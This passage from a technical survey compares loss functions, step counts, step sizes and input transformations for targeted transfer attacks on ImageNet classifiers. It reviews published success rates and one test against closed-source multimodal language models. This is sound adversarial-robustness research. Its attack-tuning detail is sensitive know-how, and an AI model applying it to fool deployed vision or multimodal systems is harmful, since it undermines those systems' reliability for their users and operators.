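The Poincaré and triplet loss led cross-entropy on all six victim models at 20 steps but trailed it on all six at 100 steps. The largest deficit was 5.3 points, on ResNet-101.

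With a single surrogate, the result depended on which network was used. The next table gives the success rates after 20, 100 and 300 steps.

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy (%) | Poincaré and triplet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 26.7 / 53.0 / 54.7 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 18.8 / 34.2 / 34.4 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 2.9 / 6.0 / 5.9 |
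| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4 | 10.1 / 14.7 / 14.7 |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 7.7 / 10.8 / 10.9 | 6.7 / 8.3 / 7.7 |
| DenseNet-121 → Inception-v3 | 1.9 / 3.3 / 3.5 | 2.1 / 3.0 / 2.7 |

From VGG-16 both losses stayed below 1%, and from Inception-v3 neither got past 3.3%. The split between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 is unlikely to be chance. Weng and colleagues averaged five runs after 300 steps. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the Poincaré and triplet loss got 54.8% and the other loss 42.7%. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the Poincaré and triplet loss got 15.0% and the other loss 18.4%. Zeng and colleagues found the same split at 200 steps.

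The loss does worst when the victim's design differs from those of all the surrogates in the ensemble. In Zeng and colleagues' test, it averaged 50.6%, compared with 58.0% for cross-entropy, and scored lower than cross-entropy on each of the four victims.

### Did the growing gradients overshoot?

Zhao and colleagues argued that the ensemble results were weak because the Poincaré loss makes the gradients grow, which amounts to too large a step size, so the attack overshoots the minimum. They thought this would hurt the attack most with dissimilar surrogates, whose combined loss surface is less smooth.

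The explanation does not fit the attack they describe, because the size of the gradient doesn't affect the length of a sign step. At most, a larger gradient could give recent gradients more weight if the attacker adds up raw gradients, but Zhao and colleagues normalised theirs. The DenseNet-121 results also count against the explanation, because the loss does worse than cross-entropy there even without an ensemble to make the loss surface rougher.

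An attack that already overshoots should also get worse with larger steps, but Zhao and colleagues did not find this when they varied the step size from 1 to 5. An earlier version of their paper suggested instead that the loss's settings, which were tuned on similar networks, did not suit dissimilar ones. That is plausible for dissimilar ensembles, but it would explain the reversal on similar ensembles only if settings chosen for 20 steps were also wrong for 100.

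*On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* also lists "gradient amplification" as a fault of the Poincaré and triplet loss. Its method transforms the logits before they enter the loss, and the paper reports considerable improvements. Such a transformation can change the gradient's direction as well as its size, so the improvement alone does not show that the gradient's size was the problem.

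Size could still matter when an attacker averages the losses of several surrogates instead of their logits. With the Poincaré loss, each surrogate's weight then depends mainly on the overall size of its logits, whereas with cross-entropy it depends on how far the surrogate is from predicting the target. This might explain some of the poor ensemble results, but nobody appears to have isolated the effect.

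Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that direction explains the loss's successes too. They started from random noise, removed the perturbation limit and turned off momentum. The Poincaré and triplet loss reached 88.1% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, against 69.3% for cross-entropy and 84.1% for the logit loss. Without momentum, no gradient accumulates and there is no noise curing to fix, yet the lead over cross-entropy was larger than in the ordinary attack. Attacking with unlimited perturbations is a different task, but the result is hard to explain if the loss helps mainly by keeping old gradients from dominating.

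### Ranking attacks that are still improving

The reversal on similar ensembles shows that a score at 20 steps reflects both how fast a loss improves the attack and how far the attack eventually gets. Cross-entropy gained 36 points between steps 20 and 100, and the Poincaré and triplet loss gained 28. When both attacks still have that much to gain, a 5-point lead at step 20 is weak evidence of which will finish ahead.

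In the original results, Li and colleagues' attack with diverse inputs and cross-entropy succeeded on only 81.2% of images even against the surrogates, the networks that supplied its gradients. The new loss raised that figure to 88.2%, so part of its advantage on the victims may have come from faster progress on the surrogates.

A short run can also hide a loss's advantage. When attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the two losses were level at 20 steps, but the Poincaré and triplet loss led by 12 points at 300 steps.

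The rest of the set-up also matters. At 20 steps, cross-entropy scored about 30% in Li and colleagues' original ensemble test and 51.6% in Zhao and colleagues' retest, a difference more than twice the gain from the new loss. The retest used all three standard additions together and a step size of 2, while the original used a step size of 0.8, the perturbation limit divided by the number of steps. Either change could have sped up the attack, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

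Even after a long run, which loss works better can depend on the target class. In a further test by Zhao and colleagues, when the target was the class ranked second for the original image, cross-entropy succeeded 89.9% of the time and the Poincaré and triplet loss 82.6%. When the target was the class ranked last, the Poincaré and triplet loss did better, at 38.2% compared with 25.1% for cross-entropy.

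## What happens when the attack runs for hundreds of iterations?

Untargeted attacks reach most of their final success within a few dozen steps, while targeted attacks can keep improving for hundreds. Zhao and colleagues posted this finding in December 2020 and presented it at NeurIPS 2021. They ran both kinds of attack with cross-entropy and the logit loss, and plotted success on the victim model against the number of steps. Untargeted success levelled off quickly, but targeted success kept rising long past step 20.

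Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, measured the same contrast at fixed points in runs of up to 400 steps. They used the common test images, a perturbation limit of 16 and a step size of 2. The table gives their success rates for the standard baseline, which used cross-entropy for untargeted attacks and the logit loss for targeted ones.

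| Surrogate → victim | Goal | 10 steps | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | untargeted | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | targeted | 16.3% | 66.9% | 71.4% | 73.4% | 74.9% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | untargeted | 82.1% | 85.8% | 86.4% | 85.9% | 85.7% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | targeted | 1.5% | 7.9% | 9.8% | 10.5% | 10.9% |

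Inception-v3 is the more informative victim model because the untargeted attack on DenseNet-121 is so close to 100% success after 10 steps that it can barely improve. On Inception-v3, the untargeted attack has plenty of room to improve but gains less than 4 percentage points over the next 390 steps. It reaches 96% of its final success rate in the first 10 steps, while the targeted attack reaches 14% of its own.

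Untargeted attacks can also benefit from more than ten steps. When Qin and colleagues used diverse inputs without momentum or smoothing, untargeted success from DenseNet-121 to Inception-v3 rose from 51.0% at step 10 to 67.9% at step 100. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) extended untargeted attacks from 10 to 50 steps, with all three standard additions and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and success on three undefended victims rose by 6.9% on average. Targeted attacks gain more from extra steps because nearly all of their success comes after the first ten.

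### Cross-entropy with a larger budget

With cross-entropy, the benefit of a longer run depends heavily on the surrogate. The next table shows one pair for each of the four surrogates Zhao and colleagues tested, and the last row gives the average over all twelve pairs.

| Surrogate → victim | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
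| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 7.7% | 10.8% | 10.9% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Average of twelve pairs | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.9% |

When the attack transfers from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, its success rate at 20 steps is less than two thirds of what it eventually reaches. Running past 20 steps adds about 3 percentage points from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, almost all of them before step 100, and adds nothing when VGG-16 is the source model. The small differences in that row are noise, since 0.7% of 1,000 images is seven images.

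Extra iterations alone therefore help cross-entropy little when the attacker has one surrogate. They help much more with an ensemble of networks related to the victim, where cross-entropy gained 36 points between steps 20 and 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are better surrogates because of their skip connections, but this can't explain why extra steps help one of them so much more than the other. The loss accounts for at least part of the failure with VGG-16 as the surrogate, because the logit loss reached 11.2% on the same pair after 300 steps.

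### Why keep going once the perturbation is at full size?

With a step size of 2, a pixel value can reach its limit in eight steps. The other 292 steps of a 300-step attack can only change which values go up and which go down.

Without random transformations, the attack soon has little left to change. If a pixel value has reached its limit and the gradient still pushes it outwards, Clip undoes each new step. If this happened to every value, the image would stop changing. In practice some values keep moving between their upper and lower limits, but the attacker is still fitting one fixed view of the image to one network.

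Diverse inputs change the task, because the surrogate sees a newly resized and padded image each time the attack applies the transformation. Over many steps, the attacker is in effect lowering the average loss over all the random transformations T:

minimise over x′:  E_T [ J(T(x′), t) ]

Each step estimates this average from a single random draw. If a change brings the image closer to the target in almost every view, the gradients keep pushing it in the same direction, but if it works only at one particular size and position, they push it one way in one step and the other way in the next. Momentum with a decay factor of 1 adds up the gradients from all the views so far, so the sign of the sum depends on what most of them have in common.

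This averaging needs many steps. If the attack transforms the image with probability 0.5, as Xie and colleagues did, a 10-step attack includes about 5 random views and a 300-step attack includes about 150. Their range of sizes allows more than 11,000 combinations of size and position, so 5 views are a very small sample.

*CAAD 2018* (2018), which describes an entry to an attack competition, offers one explanation of why different views of an image help against another network. Ideally, the attacker would draw a new network at random for each step, so that only changes that work on many networks are kept. But there are too few good networks for this, and a graphics card has too little memory to hold them. Randomly altering the input is a feasible substitute. The entrants did this after an ordinary iterative attack on several surrogates failed to produce targeted transfer, even with a larger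 perturbation limit than in the 2017 competition.

One team in that earlier competition tried random transformations and abandoned them. Kurakin and colleagues report that the transformations severely reduced the team's targeted success, even on the networks it attacked directly. The images were usually misclassified, but not as the target class. Short runs may be the reason. A targeted attack makes slower progress on any one view of the image when the view changes at every step, and the contest's time limit left few steps to compensate.

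### Diverse inputs make the extra steps pay off

Qin and colleagues also tested each of the three standard additions separately. These are the targeted success rates for transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, all with the logit loss.

| Attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign steps only | 0.9% | 5.3% | 4.5% |
| With momentum (MI) | 3.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| With gradient smoothing (TI) | 2.5% | 8.6% | 7.2% |
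| With diverse inputs (DI) | 8.4% | 54.8% | 62.6% |
| With all three | 16.3% | 66.9% | 74.9% |

Zhao and colleagues had found the same pattern. DI alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while MI or TI alone hardly improved on the poor results of plain sign steps. They think DI works better because its changing views of the image make the gradient less specific to the surrogate. Momentum can steady the attack's direction but can't make it more accurate.

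The benefit of DI is easy to miss in a short test, because it adds 7.5 points to plain sign steps at 10 steps and 58 points at 400. A long run without DI achieves very little. The 2016 attack by Liu, Chen and colleagues ran for 100 steps without random transformations, and Qin and colleagues' results suggest that several hundred more steps would not have helped it. The early pessimism was therefore roughly right about the attacks that researchers were running at the time.

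MI and TI help when combined with DI. Against Inception-v3, which is harder to fool, DI alone reached only 1.5% success after 400 steps, while the three together reached 10.9%.

### Step size

The early rule α = ε/T, which Dong and colleagues used in their momentum attack, makes each step smaller as the number of iterations T grows. With a perturbation limit ε of 16, the step size α is 1.6 for 10 iterations, 0.8 for 20 and about 0.05 for 300.

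Under this rule, adding steps does not let a pixel value move any further. A value that moves up in 60% of the steps and down in the other 40% ends up at 20% of the limit, or 3.2 out of 16, however many steps the attack has. With a fixed step of 2, the same value would drift far past 16 in 300 steps if Clip did not stop it. Instead, it stays near the limit most of the time, averaging about 12 if its moves are independent. A long attack with fixed steps therefore uses more of the permitted perturbation. It can also correct early mistakes more easily, because eight steps can move a value from the limit back to its original value.

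Zhao and colleagues found that step size makes little difference, but they tested only large steps, from 1 to 5, over 300 iterations. A value can reach the limit in 16 steps at size 1 and in 4 at size 5, so every version of the attack had more than 280 steps left to adjust a full-size perturbation. The test shows that the exact size hardly matters once steps are this large. It does not cover the old rule, which at 300 iterations would give steps about twenty times smaller than the smallest one tested.

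Step size matters more in a short run. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* found that an untargeted attack reaches a high success rate in fewer iterations with larger steps. Larger steps worked better against undefended victims, while smaller steps worked better against defended ones. Some of the low targeted success rates in early work may therefore be due to small steps as well as few iterations.

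### What a long attack costs

Zhao and colleagues ran 300 steps in about three seconds per image, in batches of 20 on an NVIDIA Tesla P100 graphics card. At that rate, attacking all 1,000 test images takes about 50 minutes. The time limit in the 2017 competition averaged five seconds per image, so a 300-step attack on one network would have fitted within it on a card as fast as the P100.

Three seconds is also very little compared with the time needed to train extra networks for each target class on additional data. Researchers who thought simple attacks could not produce targeted transfer had turned to methods that require this training. One method trains small classifiers to recognise the target class from a network's inner layers, and another trains a generator that turns any image into an attacked one. A simple iterative attack needs no training and no images other than the one it changes.

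Zhao and colleagues also argue that assuming a small iteration budget makes little sense for security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop after 20 steps. They consider any limit below several thousand artificial.

### Comparing attacks that have finished

Zhao and colleagues' main methodological lesson is that researchers should check that attacks have converged before ranking them. They use the reversal between cross-entropy and the Poincaré and triplet loss to show what goes wrong otherwise. They note that guidelines for testing defences already contain this rule, because several defences that looked strong failed when someone ran the attack for longer.

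Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reached a similar conclusion from a different set of attacks. They took 40 steps as the usual number for a targeted attack. When they ran eleven attacks for 100 steps instead and tested the images on DenseNet-201, most of the attacks improved. They then gave each attack 30 minutes per batch, however many steps that allowed. The success rate of the attack combining momentum and diverse inputs rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it reached that level in less time than the more compute-intensive Admix attack needed for 40 steps.

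The time-based test also reversed the ranking of two attacks. Momentum with diverse inputs did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM when both ran for the same number of steps, but its steps were nearly twice as fast, so it did better when both had the same amount of time. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend running attacks until their success levels off and comparing them by running time instead of step count.

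Running an attack until it plateaus shows how successful it can become, while comparing attacks at equal running time shows which to choose when time is short. Time is rarely short when an attack takes a few seconds per image, so the plateau seems more important for targeted transfer. Running time matters more for attacks that compute many gradients at each step.

In the strictest black-box setting, the attacker can't check the victim, so the plateau is hard to find from the surrogate alone. Suya and colleagues found that success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, when success on the victim was still low. An attacker who stopped at that point would lose most of the transfer. In their targeted test, the surrogate loss kept falling after success on the victim had stalled, so it doesn't show when to stop either. The practical solution is probably to choose the number of iterations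 in advance on another open network and hope that the victim behaves similarly.

### Does a long run overfit the surrogate?

Long attacks may overfit the surrogate. Dong and colleagues attributed the poor transfer of ten plain sign steps to overfitting, and by that reasoning three hundred steps should transfer even worse.

Work on untargeted attacks gives this objection some support. *LGV* (2022), which improves transfer by collecting several versions of the surrogate's weights, chose its number of attack steps by measuring success on validation images. With plain sign steps on an ordinary surrogate, success peaked at around 50 steps for every victim. With the improved surrogate, success against two Inception networks was already falling by then. Suya and colleagues found that untargeted success against an adversarially trained Inception-v3 peaked earlier, after about 10 steps, even though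 the surrogate loss kept improving until the end of the run.

Momentum doesn't reliably stop transfer from declining in long runs. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) tested attacks on networks that classify video with its sound. Transfer with plain sign steps got worse as the number of steps grew, and momentum only reduced the decline. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) runs untargeted attacks for 200 steps without momentum but only 10 with it, because the momentum attacks deteriorate in longer runs. It also warns that the usual 10 steps can underestimate many other attacks.

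Qin and colleagues' results suggest that the decline is a few percentage points at most on ordinary ImageNet networks. With momentum alone, untargeted success from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 fell from 53.2% at step 10 to 50.3% at step 400. With diverse inputs alone, targeted success from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 started at 6.3%, peaked at 33.1% and ended at 30.2%. Stopping the targeted attack at step 10 to avoid overfitting would therefore have reduced success far more than the overfitting did.

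In a recent test on commercial systems, success also levelled off, with small fluctuations. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) attacked six multimodal language models, which take both images and text, using another image as the target instead of a class. Average success was 69.5% after 100 steps, 85.5% after 300, 82.5% after 400 and 84.5% after 500. All six models were harder to fool at 400 steps than at 300. This may be overfitting, although the partial recovery at 500 suggests otherwise, and differences of 2 or 3 points are weak evidence with 100 image pairs per model.

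A benchmark has to choose a step budget, though no single budget suits every attack and victim. Wang and colleagues give targeted attacks 300 steps and untargeted attacks 10. The 300 steps are close to the plateau in most of Qin and colleagues' targeted tests. The 10 steps are about right for untargeted attacks that use only momentum, but probably too few for some that also transform the input. With the full standard baseline, untargeted success from DenseNet-121 to Inception-v3 was 81.5% at step 10 and 89.7% at step 100, so a budget of 10 would understate that attack's success by about 8 points.

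## Why does maximising a single logit work so well?

Running a cross-entropy attack for 300 steps instead of 20 raises its average success over the twelve surrogate–victim pairs only from 6.1% to 9.9%. Zhao and colleagues got far more out of the same extra steps by dropping the softmax and using the target's raw score as the whole objective:

J = −zₜ,  ∂J/∂zₜ = −1,  ∂J/∂zᵢ = 0 for every other class i

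An attacker lowers this logit loss by raising the target's logit. No other logit enters the formula, and the loss has no lower bound. Earlier attacks had also worked on logits, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, but nobody had recognised how well this simple version does at targeted transfer. They ran it with the standard baseline on the usual 1,000 images, with these success rates:

| Surrogate → victim | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
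|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 13.5% | 35.3% | 38.7% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 3.3% | 8.7% | 11.2% |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 1.2% | 2.8% | 5.3% |
| Average of twelve pairs | 8.3% | 19.7% | 22.7% |

After 300 steps, attacks using the logit loss succeed more than twice as often on average as those using cross-entropy. Weng and colleagues repeated the experiments in the first three rows and got similar success rates at 300 steps, with five-run averages of 71.8%, 37.8% and 11.6%. Success still varies widely between networks. Inception-v3 remains a poor surrogate and a hard victim, and even attacks built on ResNet-50 succeed against it only 9.4% of the time.

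Zhao and colleagues plotted the target class's confidence and rank during the attack. Both losses did equally well on the surrogate, the network that supplied the gradients, so an attacker who could see only those results would have little reason to prefer either loss. On the victim, the logit loss brought the target class to a much higher confidence and rank.

### What the loss and the extra steps add separately

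Comparing two losses at two step counts shows how much of the improvement comes from each change. For transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the four success rates are:

| Loss | 20 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 42.6% |
| Logit loss | 29.3% | 72.5% |

Starting from cross-entropy at 20 steps, the extra steps alone add 15.7 points and the new loss alone adds 2.4. Making both changes adds 45.6 points, whereas independent effects would add 18.1. The other 27.5 points, or 60% of the gain, come from the combination.

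This split adds the gains in percentage points, but the conclusion also holds if we treat them as multipliers. The extra steps alone multiply the success rate by 1.58, and the new loss alone by 1.09. Together, these factors would raise 26.9% to about 46%, far below the 72.5% that the attack reached with both changes.

With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, the baseline success rate is 0.7%. Extra steps alone change it by −0.1 points, which is noise, and the new loss alone adds 2.6 points. Using both adds 10.5 points, which is 8.0 more than the sum of their separate effects. Over all twelve surrogate-victim pairs, the average gain is 16.6 points, and 10.5 of those are gains beyond the separate effects. The averages that Weng and colleagues published show a similar split for ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, where 24.7 of the 44.8 points are beyond the separate effects.

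A researcher who tried only one of the two changes could therefore have missed most of the benefit. Testing the logit loss at the usual 20 steps on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 would have shown a gain of 2.4 points, which is easy to dismiss on 1,000 images. The gain rises to 23.9 points at 100 steps and 29.9 at 300. Someone who kept cross-entropy and ran a VGG-16 attack for longer would have seen no improvement.

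### Is the constant gradient the reason?

Zhao and colleagues attribute the logit loss's success to its constant gradient, and *S4ST* likewise calls the loss a direct solution to vanishing gradients. But the standard baseline uses only the gradient's sign, so the gradient's size doesn't affect the size of each step. The gradient is also constant only at the target's logit, and its size and direction at the pixels depend on the image and on every layer in between.

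The constant gradient has two real benefits. One is that the logit loss avoids the rounding error in pₜ − 1. The other appears when the attacker uses several surrogates. With K of them, the average of their logit losses is

J = −(1/K) Σₖ zₜ⁽ᵏ⁾

where zₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the target's logit on surrogate k. This is also the logit loss of their averaged logits, so it makes no difference whether the attacker averages losses or logits. Every surrogate keeps the same factor at its target logit throughout the run, unlike with averaged cross-entropy losses. This may help explain why Zhao and colleagues found the logit loss far ahead when they attacked three networks of different designs and tested on a fourth. A surrogate can still count for more than the others under the logit loss if its logits respond more strongly to the pixels.

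For a single surrogate, rounding aside, the improvement must come from the gradient's direction. That would also explain why the extra steps and the new loss work so much better together. With the logit loss, each new random view of the image gives the attacker another estimate of how to raise the target's logit, whereas with cross-entropy that estimate increasingly concerns the target's closest competing classes on the surrogate.

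Raising the target logit does not guarantee that the model predicts the target class, because other logits can rise too. In the earlier toy example, raising "ship" from 1 to 6 would not change the prediction if "dog" rose from 5 to 7 at the same time. The other logits do rise considerably under the logit loss, but the target's logit rises faster, and the attack easily fools the surrogate. The risk may be greater when the target's logit is already close to the highest. When the target is the class ranked second for the original image, cross-entropy does better than the logit loss, at 89.9% against 83.8%.

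### The Carlini–Wagner margin loss

The obvious way to remove this risk is the C&W loss, which rewards the target's lead instead of its score. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed it for white-box attacks, with a confidence parameter κ that caps the lead it rewards:

J = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ )

Suppose the logits are 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 6 for ship, and ship is the target. With κ = 0, the loss is already at its minimum of 0, so its gradient is zero. With κ = 10, the loss is −1 and keeps falling until ship's logit leads by 10. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, describes κ as a stopping criterion and warns that with κ = 0, a slight further change to the image may undo the attack.

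Carlini and Wagner chose the margin loss after comparing seven objectives on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network predict a chosen digit. For randomly chosen targets, the changes found with cross-entropy were 21 to 27% larger than those found with the margin loss, depending on how they kept pixel values within the valid range. They attributed this to the way their attack adds the loss to a penalty on the size of the change. No fixed weighting of the two terms suited cross-entropy throughout a run. The standard transfer attack has no such penalty, so this argument against cross-entropy does not apply to it.

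Their transfer test is more relevant. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST, attacked one and tested the resulting images on the other. Success rose steadily to nearly 100% as they raised κ from 0 to 20. They also attacked a victim trained with defensive distillation, a defence that makes a network's logits so large that cross-entropy gradients often round to zero. Transfer to that victim needed κ = 40 to reach 100%. A larger lead on the surrogate therefore helped considerably, though ten digit classes and two networks of the same design are a much easier test than ImageNet.

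On ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues found that raising κ improved transfer up to a point and then made it worse. In an earlier version of their paper, the margin loss trailed the logit loss by about 20% on average with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

A low κ probably hurts because it wastes steps. Once the target leads by κ, new views of the image contribute no gradient. The momentum sum still holds the old gradients, so the attack repeats its last step until some view brings the lead below κ again. But this can't explain why the margin loss also trails without the cap, when it is simply the logit loss plus one extra term:

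J = −zₜ + maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ

The comparison therefore isolates the effect of lowering the highest non-target logit, and in these tests doing so made the attacks less successful. This fits Zhao and colleagues' conjecture that suppressing other classes hinders the attack.

Suppose, for example, that the target is "tabby cat", the strongest rival is "tiger cat", and making one pixel brighter raises the tabby logit by 2 and the tiger-cat logit by 3. The logit loss makes the pixel brighter. The margin loss makes it darker, because brightening it would cut the target's lead by 1. Darkening the pixel helps on the surrogate, even though it gives up the gain in the tabby logit. But if the victim still classifies the image as the original dog, the target has to beat the dog class rather than "tiger cat", and brightening the pixel would have been the better choice.

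The highest-scoring class other than the target can also change during the attack. It is usually the true class at first, and later it may be one class that resembles the target and then another. Momentum adds up gradients that push down these different classes, which might be why Zhao and colleagues saw the margin loss converge so slowly.

The conjecture goes too far if it means that suppressing other classes never helps. Zeng and colleagues beat the plain logit loss on dissimilar ensembles while suppressing the true class and other high-scoring classes. The problem may instead be that the margin loss gives a single rival as much weight as the target. Weng and colleagues' analysis is consistent with this, since it derives the logit loss as the limiting case of a cross-entropy that spreads suppression evenly over all the rivals.

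### Attacks that train a model for each target class

Before these results, the best targeted transfer came from generators and small classifiers that attackers trained separately for each target class. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) introduced TTP, which trains generators to make an attacked image's outputs on the surrogate resemble those of real target-class images. Each generator trains for 20 epochs on 50,000 source images and 1,300 images of the target class. In the paper's own tests from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, TTP reached a targeted success rate of 81.6%, while the best iterative attack in the comparison reached 19.4%.

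Most of that 62-point lead disappeared when Zhao and colleagues ran the logit attack for 300 steps. They used ten target classes and tested both methods on their 1,000 images. The surrogate was either ResNet-50 alone or four ResNets of different depths.

| Perturbation limit | Attack | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | Four ResNets → DenseNet-121 | Four ResNets → VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
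| 16 | TTP | 79.6% | 78.6% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| 16 | Logit | 75.9% | 72.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| 8 | TTP | 37.5% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| 8 | Logit | 44.5% | 46.8% | 92.6% | 87.0% |

TTP does slightly better with one surrogate at the usual limit. The logit attack matches or beats it everywhere else, and leads by nearly 30 points on DenseNet-121 with four surrogates and a limit of 8. Zhao and colleagues suggest that TTP depends on drawing recognisable patterns of the target class, and that a tight limit leaves little room for them. They also suggest that a generator already learns good target features from one surrogate and a large set of images, so it gains less from three more surrogates.

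Generators may still be worth pursuing despite this comparison. Weng and colleagues later trained generators with a rescaled cross-entropy instead of TTP's loss, and without any images of the target class. For transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, this raised the success rate from 81.6% to 90.6%, compared with 75.9% for the logit attack, although the test images were different.

The amount of computation is harder to compare. A generator needs a single pass to attack an image, while the logit attack needs 300 gradient computations, so a generator could need less computation overall for an attacker who wants thousands of images with the same target. But *Two Heads Are Better Than One* points out that the attacker must train a new generator for every combination of surrogate and target class, so covering all of ImageNet from one surrogate would take 1,000 generators.

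The other main competitor was a version of the feature distribution attack (FDA) from *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020). It optimises the image to satisfy classifiers at several of the surrogate's inner layers at once. The code was not public, so Zhao and colleagues compared the methods only on the unlimited attack from random noise, which Inkawhich and colleagues had also run. This attack runs for 200 steps without momentum, which Inkawhich and colleagues had found harmful in this setting.

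| Surrogate → victim | FDA | Cross-entropy | Poincaré and triplet | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 65.8% | 69.3% | 88.1% | 84.1% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 48.1% | 54.1% | 67.8% | 74.2% |

All three simple losses beat FDA on both victims, though the logit loss trails the Poincaré and triplet loss on DenseNet-121.

The cross-entropy column is the most surprising. Inkawhich and colleagues ran an ordinary iterative attack for the same 200 steps and reported only 10.1% on DenseNet-121 and 6.1% on VGG-16. Zhao and colleagues' version added gradient smoothing and diverse inputs, which probably account for most of the increase to 69.3% and 54.1%. FDA's large lead in the original test therefore seems to come more from a weak baseline than from the extra classifiers.

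At the usual limit of 16, the evidence against FDA is weaker. Inkawhich and colleagues ran it for just ten steps, with these results beside the logit attack's at 300:

| Surrogate → victim | FDA, 10 steps | Logit, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 57.9% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 43.5% | 62.7% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 50.1% | 43.7% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 48.0% | 38.7% |

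The two columns come from different images and targets, so small differences between them mean little. Inkawhich and colleagues also tested only on images that both networks classified correctly, and chose FDA's layers by measuring transfer between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. FDA still has the higher figure in both rows where DenseNet-121 is the surrogate, after a thirtieth of the steps. A fair test would run FDA for 300 steps with diverse inputs, and FDA might well score higher on some pairs.

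### One perturbation for every image

The logit loss can also produce a universal perturbation, a single pattern that pushes many different images into the same class. Earlier methods for targeted universal perturbations optimised the pattern over a large set of images. Zhao and colleagues used no images at all. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they started from a uniform grey picture, ran the attack for 300 steps with a limit of 16, and added the resulting pattern to all 1,000 test images. The success rates, averaged over the classes, were as follows:

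| Network | Cross-entropy | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.7% | 21.8% |
| VGG-16 | 20.1% | 65.9% |

These figures measure transfer from a grey picture to photographs, with each pattern tested on the network that produced it. The logit loss improves this kind of transfer too, by a factor of about 2.5 on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 and more than 3 on VGG-16.

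The result fits the explanation based on direction. A grey picture contains no object, so a pattern that works on it has to supply all the evidence for the target. When the attacker adds the pattern to a photograph of a dog, the strongest competing class changes. A pattern tuned with cross-entropy to suppress the competing classes on the grey picture may therefore suppress the wrong ones on the photograph. A pattern that raises the target's logit as far as possible is more likely to keep it above the logits of whatever classes the photograph contains.

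### Do the perturbations look like the target?

Some of these patterns show recognisable traits of the target class. Zhao and colleagues saw such traits in images built without a perturbation limit. They also found that universal patterns made with the logit loss looked more like the target class than those made with cross-entropy. Naseer and colleagues published similar pictures from a generator trained to produce fire trucks, showing its output before the step that limits the perturbation.

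Zhao and colleagues connect this with the difference between robust and non-robust features. A robust feature, such as a characteristic shape, still indicates its class after small changes to the image, and people can usually see it. A non-robust feature also helps a network predict the class, but small changes can reverse it, and people don't notice it. Non-robust features are enough for untargeted transfer, but Zhao and colleagues suggest that targeted transfer depends on robust features, because different networks, and people, are likely to learn the same ones.

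How far the attack raises the target logit probably affects whether such features appear. When Carlini and Wagner started from a black image and looked for the smallest change that would make a network classify it as each digit, none of the resulting images looked like a digit to a person. Their attack stopped soon after the prediction changed, while the logit loss has no stopping point. This evidence is only suggestive because digits and photographs are so different.

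The visible patterns are weaker evidence about ordinary attacks on photographs. They are clearest when the perturbation has no size limit, and Zhao and colleagues would not expect them to change what a person sees when the limit is small. VGG-16 also fits poorly with the idea that a pattern which works on many images must consist of features that other networks share. It gives by far the most successful universal perturbations, yet ordinary logit attacks built on it succeed only 11.2% of the time on ResNet-50 and 13.2% on DenseNet-121.

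## Can cross-entropy be repaired by rescaling the logits?

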